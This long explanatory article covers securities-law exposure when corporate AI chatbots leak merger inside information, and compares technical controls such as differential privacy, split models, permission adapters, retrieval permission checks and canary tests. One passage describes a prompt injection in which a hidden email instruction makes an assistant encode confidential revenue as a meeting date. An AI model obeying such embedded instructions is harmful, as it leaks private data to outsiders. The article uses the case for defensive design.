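In 2000, the SEC accepted that some companies with widely followed websites might eventually be able to disclose news by posting it there. It also wrote that the public needs adequate notice of a press conference or investor call, and that the SEC might be sceptical if a company departed from how it usually announces news. Alder has never told investors to learn about mergers by questioning its chatbot. It could meet the disclosure requirement by publishing a press release through a major news service, but that would make the deal public.

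Regulation FD can therefore require Alder to publish the information after an honest mistake that benefited nobody. Alder would violate the rule only if it learned of the mistake and failed to publish in time. The SEC could then seek a penalty or a court order, and could also act against an individual at Alder who was responsible. Investors could not sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5 solely because Alder missed the deadline.

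### Unlawful disclosure in the European Union

Alder would face broader rules if its shares traded on an EU exchange. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation (MAR) applies based on the kind of information involved and does not require a breach of duty. Sack and Ronald explain that inside information under article 7 must be precise, non-public, related to a company or its securities, and likely to have a significant effect on the price if made public. Information about a future event can be precise if the event may reasonably be expected to occur and the details are specific enough to indicate the effect on the price.

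The sentence "Alder's board has accepted $42 a share" clearly meets this test. A fine-tuned model's remark that Alder's shares "could include a takeover premium" probably doesn't, because it doesn't indicate whether a deal exists. A series of answers that together reveal the buyer, price and date would be more like the memo than the remark.

Under article 10, a person who has inside information may not disclose it to anyone else except in the normal exercise of a job, profession or duties. A disclosure can break this rule even if no one gains from it or trades on the information. The ban covers companies as well as individuals. People who did not get the information through a position such as a job or a directorship are covered only if they know or ought to know that it is inside information.

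In 2025 Norway's financial regulator fined a company NOK 10 million (about $1 million) under these rules, which also apply in Norway. According to Plesner's *Norwegian Issuer Fined For Disclosing Inside Information At Pre-close Calls* (2025), the company had disclosed inside information in calls with analysts shortly before a reporting period ended. The case is not a precedent for accidental disclosure by software, because people held those calls and decided what to say.

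A case against Alder is still easier to bring under article 10 than under US tipping law. Alder has the information, and giving a merger price to a random visitor is not a normal part of anyone's job. The main uncertainty is whether a company "discloses" information when its chatbot reveals it without anyone intending that. A regulator could point out that Alder chose what to connect to the chatbot. Finanstilsynet, the Norwegian regulator, says the country's finance ministry expects companies to be able to document their control over disclosures of inside information. Alder would find that hard if it could not say which files its chatbot could search.

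The provider's position is less certain. Alder's memo may influence the weights of a model that the provider hosts, even though none of the provider's employees has read it. In *Artificial intelligence and EU insider regulation*, Dittrich sees substantial legal uncertainty about who possesses inside information and who is liable when an AI system trades. The same uncertainty could arise when a model discloses inside information.

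MAR would also change Ben's position. Sack and Ronald write that its ban on insider dealing covers anyone who trades using inside information, if they know or ought to know that it is inside information. The words "strictly confidential" at the top of the memo would make it hard for Ben to claim ignorance, and the fact that nobody at Alder breached a duty would not help him.

Ann is probably still safe, because she received a recommendation but no inside information that she could recognize. Under recital 28 of MAR, research based on public data is not in itself inside information, though Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a worry that AI users may gain a "structural insider advantage" by analysing data faster than other investors.

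### When the secret can no longer wait

Article 17(8) of MAR resembles Regulation FD. If a company discloses inside information to a third party in the normal course of someone's work, it must publish the information simultaneously if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was not. MAR sets no 24-hour limit for prompt publication. The company need not publish if the recipient has a duty of confidentiality. The recipient can be anyone, so a disclosure to Ben could count even if he owned no shares.

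Alder's lawyers could argue that article 17(8) does not apply, because a chatbot's accidental disclosure is not made in the normal course of anyone's work. But they would then come close to admitting unlawful disclosure under article 10, and another part of article 17 would probably require Alder to publish the information anyway.

A company must normally publish inside information as soon as possible. It can delay only under certain conditions, including that it can keep the information confidential. Once the chatbot gives the price to a stranger, Alder no longer meets that condition and must publish. A regulator might even argue that Alder never met it, because the memo was in the public chatbot's index from the start. Like the SEC's case against Virtu, that argument would not require proof that an outsider had seen anything.

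EU law no longer requires companies to immediately publish the intermediate steps of a long process, such as merger talks, but companies must keep those steps confidential in the meantime. A&O Shearman's *ESMA consults on streamlining MAR guidelines* (2026) dates the change to June 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Market Abuse Regulation developments* (2026) adds that the European Commission adopted a list of the final events that do require publication. A signed merger agreement would normally be a final event, so Alder would probably still need to justify its nine-day delay.

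The UK kept its own version of MAR after leaving the EU. Its ban on unlawful disclosure is essentially the same, and also applies whether or not the discloser benefits personally. In *Primary Market Bulletin 65* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tells companies to keep following the UK rules while the EU changes its own. In the UK, a company may delay publishing inside information only if immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests, the delay is unlikely to mislead the public, and the company can keep the information confidential. The FCA reviewed how companies used such delays and found no widespread failings, but the companies it contacted were not a random sample.

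### What regulators have said about AI

UK firms have the clearest statement of how a regulator intends to treat AI. *The AI Insider Problem*, by the compliance consultancy ACA Group, reports that the FCA will rely on existing rules and does not plan to add AI-specific ones. ACA infers that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible if an AI tool contributes to a poor outcome. In its example, an agent told to compile everything the firm knows about a client searches files on both sides of an information barrier, the rules and technical limits that keep inside information from colleagues who trade. ACA sells advice on such problems, but the example follows directly from how these agents work.

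The FCA has also warned about automating the handling of inside information. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for UK PLCs* (2026) reports the FCA's finding that compliance software sometimes opened insider lists or filed notices of delayed disclosure automatically, without giving anyone a real chance to reconsider. Smaller companies that outsource this work still need to understand it well enough to use their own judgment. If Alder used software to detect leaks from its chatbot, an alert could help an official decide whether to publish, but a person would still need to check that the leak was real and the information important.

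The FCA received 3,806 reports of suspicious transactions and orders in 2025 and attributed 82% of them to insider dealing, according to CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*. It also suggested that firms consider whether AI tools could improve their monitoring for suspicious trades. A large purchase of Alder shares shortly before the announcement could lead to a suspicious transaction report even if nobody had noticed the chatbot's answer.

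None of these statements covers a listed company whose public chatbot accidentally reveals inside information, and no regulator appears to have published specific guidance on such a leak. The revised EU guidelines on delayed disclosure, which Regulation Tomorrow's *Market Conduct* dates to October 16, 2026, also concern publication in general.

### The regimes compared

The table separates disclosure, publication and trading under MAR because they bind different people. The UK rules follow the same pattern.

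| Rule | Who is bound | State of mind | Trade needed? | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections 15(g) and 204A | US brokers and investment advisers | No intent required, but controls must be reasonable | No | Penalty or court order |
| Regulation FD | US listed companies and people who speak for them | Knowledge or recklessness decides whether publication must be simultaneous or prompt | No | Duty to publish, then SEC action if the company fails to |
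| MAR article 10, disclosure | People and companies that have inside information | Some must know or ought to know what it is | No | Fine |
| MAR article 17, publication | Companies with securities on EU markets | No intent required | No | Duty to publish, and a possible fine |
| MAR article 8, insider dealing | People and companies that have inside information | Some must know or ought to know what it is | Yes | Fine |

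The bank faces the most direct US risk, because the SEC can act against it over its access settings alone. Alder's main duty under US law begins only after a senior official learns of the leak, but in Europe the disclosure itself may be unlawful.

### Does a reasonableness standard protect careful firms?

Michael and colleagues point out that sections 15(g) and 204A do not require perfection. A firm that has a leak may still have met its duty if its controls suited its business and it tested and enforced them. If a bank keeps deal files away from traders, checks permissions every month and can show which employee made each query, one unexpected answer from its language model should not prove that its controls were unreasonable.

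Courts judge reasonableness partly by what other firms do, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the industry has not yet agreed on standards for AI. A bank therefore can't follow a checklist and know that it is safe. The Virtu case did little to help, because it ended before a court decided which controls the law requires. Virtu maintained throughout that its policies were reasonable, but it still spent more than two years in litigation and paid $2.5 million. An industry standard could also be too low, since letting traders search deal files would be no safer if every bank did it.

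This objection is strongest for leaks that firms don't yet know how to test for, such as a fine-tuned model that paraphrases a memo or an assistant whose choice of examples hints at a deal. It is much weaker for an index that every employee can search through the same account, because banks knew how to keep deal files from traders long before they had language models, and the SEC has treated a shared login as a failure to do so.

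## Three ways to keep inside information from the wrong user

A company can try to keep a deal secret from a model's users in three main ways. It can limit how much each document affects the model during training, train separate models for groups with different permissions, or check permissions before the software retrieves anything. Checking permissions would help Alder most, as long as its file permissions are correct.

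### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one training document can change the result. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one also contains the Alder memo. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of sets that differ in one document and every set S of possible results,

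P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that training without the memo would probably have produced much the same model. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions, and the guarantee is "pure" when δ is zero. Because S can be any set of results, the limit covers paraphrases and hints as well as quotations.

Developers usually meet this condition by clipping gradients and adding noise during training. For each training example, the software computes a gradient, the change to the weights that would most quickly make that example's text more probable. If the gradient g is longer than a fixed limit C, the software clips it to length C by multiplying it by C/‖g‖. It then sums the gradients for a batch, adds random noise in proportion to C and updates the weights. Clipping limits the memo's influence on each update, and the noise hides much of what remains. The noise also hides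 useful patterns, so the model usually performs worse.

Suppose a model trained without the memo would give the $42 price in 1% of answers to some question. With pure ε = 1, adding the memo can raise that to at most 2.7%. But ten files may describe the deal, and for k documents the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. Ten documents therefore give ε = 10, and the bound on the probability ratio grows from e¹, about 2.7, to e¹⁰, about 22,000. Since 22,000 times 1% is more than 100%, the bound no longer limits how often the model gives the price. If the guarantee also has an allowance δ of one in a million, that grows to about 1.3%.

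Bhatt and colleagues make the same objection about company data in general, because a user may lack access to a whole group of related records. Alder could restore the 2.7 limit for ten files by setting ε to 0.1 per document, but that requires far more noise. It could also treat all the deal's files as one unit when clipping, but it would then have to find every file that mentions the deal, and if it can do that, it could leave those files out instead.

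These bounds are worst cases, and actual leakage can be much lower. Noor and colleagues recovered no planted secrets from models trained with differential privacy. Still, Alder could not cite the per-document guarantee as proof that its deal was safe.

### Combining two models trained on different files

In February 2026, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) proposed a method with a different guarantee in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*. The company splits its training files into two halves, fine-tunes one model on each, and keeps the original base model. All three models compute probabilities for the next token, and the software combines them:

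1. It divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean. This keeps one very high probability from distorting the comparison of all the others.
2. For each fine-tuned model, it keeps the values of the ten tokens that contribute most to the difference from the base model. It resets the rest to the base model's values, apart from a common scaling factor.
3. For each token, it takes the smaller of the two fine-tuned models' values, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

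Suppose only ten prices are possible and the memo is in the first half. The first model gives "42" a probability of 91% and each other price 1%, while the second gives every price 10%. An older method takes the smaller of the two raw probabilities for each price and rescales, which leaves "42" at 53%. Using relative probabilities instead lowers "42" to 15%, even without step 2.

The guarantee compares the combined model, r, with the model that never trained on the secret, q. For any token y after a prompt x,

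r(y|x) / q(y|x) ≤ (t_r / t_q) × e^k

t_r and t_q are the geometric means of the two models' probabilities, and k measures how far apart the two fine-tuned models are after step 2. On a set of mathematics abstracts, k was at most 0.004 for 99% of prompts, so e^k was almost exactly 1. The older method's limit at the same point was e^11.6, or about 110,000. Segal and colleagues expect t_r / t_q to be small for most prompts but don't prove that it always is.

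They tested the method mainly on Llama 2 7B, an old open model, and trained for 50 epochs to encourage memorization. The last column of the table gives results for text that the unprotected model had not been trained on.

| Extraction test | Unprotected model | Combined model | Text not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ten-digit ID for a name | 73% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| Average digits recovered before an error | 7.4 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
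| Next token of a mathematics abstract | 84% | 46% | 38% |
| Next token of a story | 92% | 60% | 45% |
| Next token of computer code | 84% | 60% | 51% |

The ID results are very good, and they are the most relevant to a deal price. The method also worked with LoRA, cutting the average number of digits recovered from 9.79 to 0.39. The combined model predicted new text slightly better than the unprotected one. For mathematics, it got 50% of tokens right, compared with 47% for the unprotected model. However, the unprotected model had trained on only half the data, so the comparison doesn't show what a company would lose by giving up a single model trained on everything.

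The guarantee holds only if at least one of the two models never trained on the secret or on anything equivalent to it. If the memo is in one half and a board paper with the same price is in the other, both models may give "42" a high probability, and taking the smaller value will not remove it. If Alder assigned ten deal files to the halves at random, the chance of all ten landing in the same half would be one in 512.

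*DOMBA* (2024), an earlier method from the same researchers, deals with this by putting access levels that share sensitive information in the same half. Segal and colleagues also cite evidence that similar methods protect about as well when up to 33% of the data overlaps. But that finding concerns the whole dataset, so it would not help Alder if its price were in the overlap.

The method also withholds the price from everyone, including Alder's finance chief, so it suits a public chatbot but not an assistant for the deal team.

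### A separate adapter for each permission group

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to let different users draw on different training data. The method divides a company's files into domains, each made up of files that require the same access rights, and trains a LoRA adapter on each domain. A separate login system identifies the user and decides which adapter to switch on. If the login system works correctly and users cannot change their own credentials, no answer depends on weights trained on a domain the user is not allowed to access.

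Users often have access to several domains, and Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways to serve them. Running several adapters at once made answers much worse beyond two domains. Merging trained adapters worked better, but quality still fell as the number grew. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains worked best. Ten domains allow up to 1,023 combinations, and if each adapter took an hour, training them one after another would take about six weeks. The researchers expect real companies to need far fewer adapters.

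They measured separation in two ways. First, they switched on the wrong adapter and measured how much quality fell. On short factual questions, exact-match accuracy dropped by up to about 50 percentage points. Second, they used a membership test to try to distinguish the active adapter's training records from another domain's. Its average AUROC was at least 0.93 on four of the five datasets. A high score shows that the domains are separate, but also that each adapter has memorized a lot about its own files, so anyone who reaches the wrong adapter could learn a great deal.

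The comparison was a single adapter trained on all the domains, with a label such as "use domain 1" in each prompt. The membership test scored between 0.50 and 0.59, close to guessing. The labels differed by only a token or two and had little effect on the model.

Another drawback of separate adapters is that each learns from less data. On new factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the right answer 17% of the time with one shared adapter and 2% with separate ones. On three of the other datasets, the two approaches performed about equally well.

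The domains also have to match the permissions on the files. If Alder trained one adapter for its 80 finance staff and included the merger folder, all 80 could query a model trained on the memo, which only six people may open. Bhatt and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a user may query a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to train it.

Their software looks for a group of users and a set of documents that everyone in the group may open. Finding the largest such match is computationally hard, so the software starts with each existing access list, finds all the documents that everyone on the list can open, then adds any other users who can open them all. It keeps the match with the most user-document pairs. If all 3,000 Alder employees can open the same 2,000 documents, that makes six million pairs. The six people on the merger list might share 2,500 documents,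 or 15,000 pairs, so the software would choose the company-wide model and leave out the memo. Microsoft uses a version of this approach in Copilot Tuning.

Two 2026 papers develop adapter systems further. *PermDoRA* trains one adapter per domain and merges the ones a user's role allows. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* ties adapters to secret keys in the prompt. In tests that included Enron email, it greatly reduced leaks of personal information when the key was wrong or missing. But it controls only which adapter the model uses, so someone with a valid key can still extract whatever that adapter has memorized.

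### Checking permissions before retrieval

Before it searches, a retrieval system can remove the documents that the user may not open. It then picks the k best matches from those that remain. When a visitor asks whether Alder will stay independent, the system never scores the merger memo, and last year's annual report ranks first.

The model is then just as likely to give any particular answer as it would be if the memo did not exist. In differential privacy notation, ε is zero for that document and user. This holds only if the memo has not affected anything else in the system, including the model's weights, saved summaries and the statistics that some search software calculates across all files.

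Telling the model not to reveal the memo is much weaker than a permission check, because the memo is still in the prompt. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) notes that models often use all the information available to them without recognizing access limits. In earlier experiments, telling models not to repeat retrieved text barely reduced copying, and telling them to hide a number sometimes made the number easier to infer. A permission check avoids both problems because it keeps the memo out of the prompt.

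The check has to cover everyone who will read the answer. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Bob emails Alice to ask for a meeting and hides an instruction in the email for her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and use that number as the day of the meeting. When Alice asks her assistant for a reply, it drafts one proposing May 7. If she sends it, Bob learns that revenue is $7 million. Alice could review the draft and still approve it, and a filter for confidential text would not flag it.

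Checking only Alice's permissions would not stop this, because she is allowed to read the revenue file. Under the rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose, the software would leave the file out unless Alice explicitly agreed to use it, because Bob is not allowed to read it. Anyone could read the answers from a chatbot on Alder's public website, so the software should search only documents that Alder has already published.

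### Where a permission check fails

A check enforces the permissions the company has set, even if they are wrong. The check itself can also fail, as when Copilot summarized emails that a policy should have blocked.

Text that the assistant writes is harder to protect, because it may not carry the permissions of its sources. Suppose the bank advising Alder has 12 people on that deal and 10 on a bid for Rowan, Alder's competitor, with two people on both teams. An assistant writes a weekly summary of both deals and saves it in a folder open to the whole industrials group. The memos are still restricted, but anyone in the group can retrieve the summary.

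Michael and colleagues warn that a model using a shared knowledge base could infer relationships between deals as well as retrieve secrets from them. They suggest separating data by deal team, company or contractual restriction, encrypting restricted data separately, and requiring approval before a model uses it.

A stricter solution is to let people read a summary only if they are allowed to read all its sources. In this example, only two people could read it. The same rule would have to apply to any notes an assistant keeps between conversations. This rule would make many summaries almost useless, so a bank would probably do better to have its assistant write a separate summary for each deal.

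Checking each document separately also doesn't stop people from inferring inside information from several documents they are allowed to see. Alder would therefore have to restrict even files that only hint at the merger, such as the takeover lawyers' invoices.

Finally, a user who is allowed to see the answer can pass it on. For example, the finance chief could ask for a summary of the deal and email it to a friend without the software breaking any of its rules.

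### Deletion, updates, cost and proof

The table treats the two ways of limiting what training reveals separately, because their costs and guarantees differ.

| Method | To delete the memo | To add a new file | Main cost | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Retrain | Train again | Worse answers and more computing | A limit on each document's effect, which weakens for groups |
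| Two combined models | Retrain the half with the memo | Retrain one half | Three models run for every token | A limit on extraction if one half lacks the secret |
| Separate adapters | Delete or retrain every adapter trained on it | Retrain the adapters that need it | Many adapters, each with less data | No forbidden domain affected the weights used |
| Permission check | Remove it from the store, index and saved summaries | Index it, often within minutes | Keeping permissions correct | No forbidden passage entered the prompt |

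Deleting a deal's information is easier when each deal has its own adapter than when a single model is fine-tuned on everything. But if Alder had trained an adapter for every combination of ten domains, 512 of them would have been trained on the merger files. Staff changes are simpler to handle, because when someone leaves the deal team, the login system can stop offering them the adapter without any retraining.

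A permission check works best for a secret that lasts nine days because it takes effect at once and documents can be deleted quickly. Companies can use fine-tuning to teach a model their style and standard documents, which rarely need to mention a live deal. If a company uses both methods, Bhatt and colleagues would require that everyone in a conversation be allowed to read every document used to fine-tune the model and every retrieved passage.

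*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes controlling access by adjusting a shared model's internal representations. It argues that cleanly separating restricted knowledge from general abilities in a model's weights is nearly impossible, which is a good reason to keep the memo out of shared weights.

### Audit logs

A useful log records who asked, what permissions they had at the time, which documents and adapter the software used, and what the model wrote. Michael and colleagues suggest that firms ask whether compliance staff can review these outputs and whether monitoring can detect AI-informed trades in companies connected to restricted information.

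For a fine-tuned model, the log can show which adapter produced an answer but not which training document influenced it. Logs also need protection, because if they store retrieved passages in full, they become another copy of the deal files. Recording document numbers instead may be safer.

### Planted test secrets

A tester can plant an invented secret, called a canary, and see whether the system reveals it. For example, Alder could put a memo about the sale of an invented company at $57.30 a share in a restricted folder. If an unauthorized test user then gets both the name and the price, the system has leaked the secret. The company should be invented because a false story about a real listed company could mislead investors if it became public.

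Segal and colleagues planted sequences of three random words in training data and measured how highly the model ranked them against other possible sequences. An exposure score of w means that a sequence ranks in the top 2^(−w) of all sequences. With three copies of each planted sequence, the unprotected model's average score was 28, or roughly the top one in 268 million. The combined model's average was 1.4, the same as for sequences nobody had planted, and it stayed between 1.4 and 1.7 with one, three or ten copies.

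A system's failure to reveal a canary is reassuring only if it could have revealed it. Jayaraman and colleagues describe an audit in which the tester asks the same question as two users, one with access to the domain and one without. If only the authorized user gets the planted price, the control has worked in that test. If neither user gets it, the model may not have learned the price, or the question may have been a poor one.

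The number of test questions matters too. If 1,000 independent questions produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 visitor questions over nine days would produce about 30 leaks. The test questions also have to resemble real use, including long conversations and deliberate attacks.

Searching answers for the planted name or price will miss subtler effects, such as the model using more examples about takeovers. To detect these, a tester could ask 1,000 ordinary questions as an unauthorized user, first with the planted memo in the store and then without it. The tester would train a classifier on some of the answers to predict whether the memo was in the store, then test it on the rest. If the permission check works, the classifier should be right about half the time. A score well above that would suggest that information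 from the memo is reaching the model by another route, such as a saved summary.
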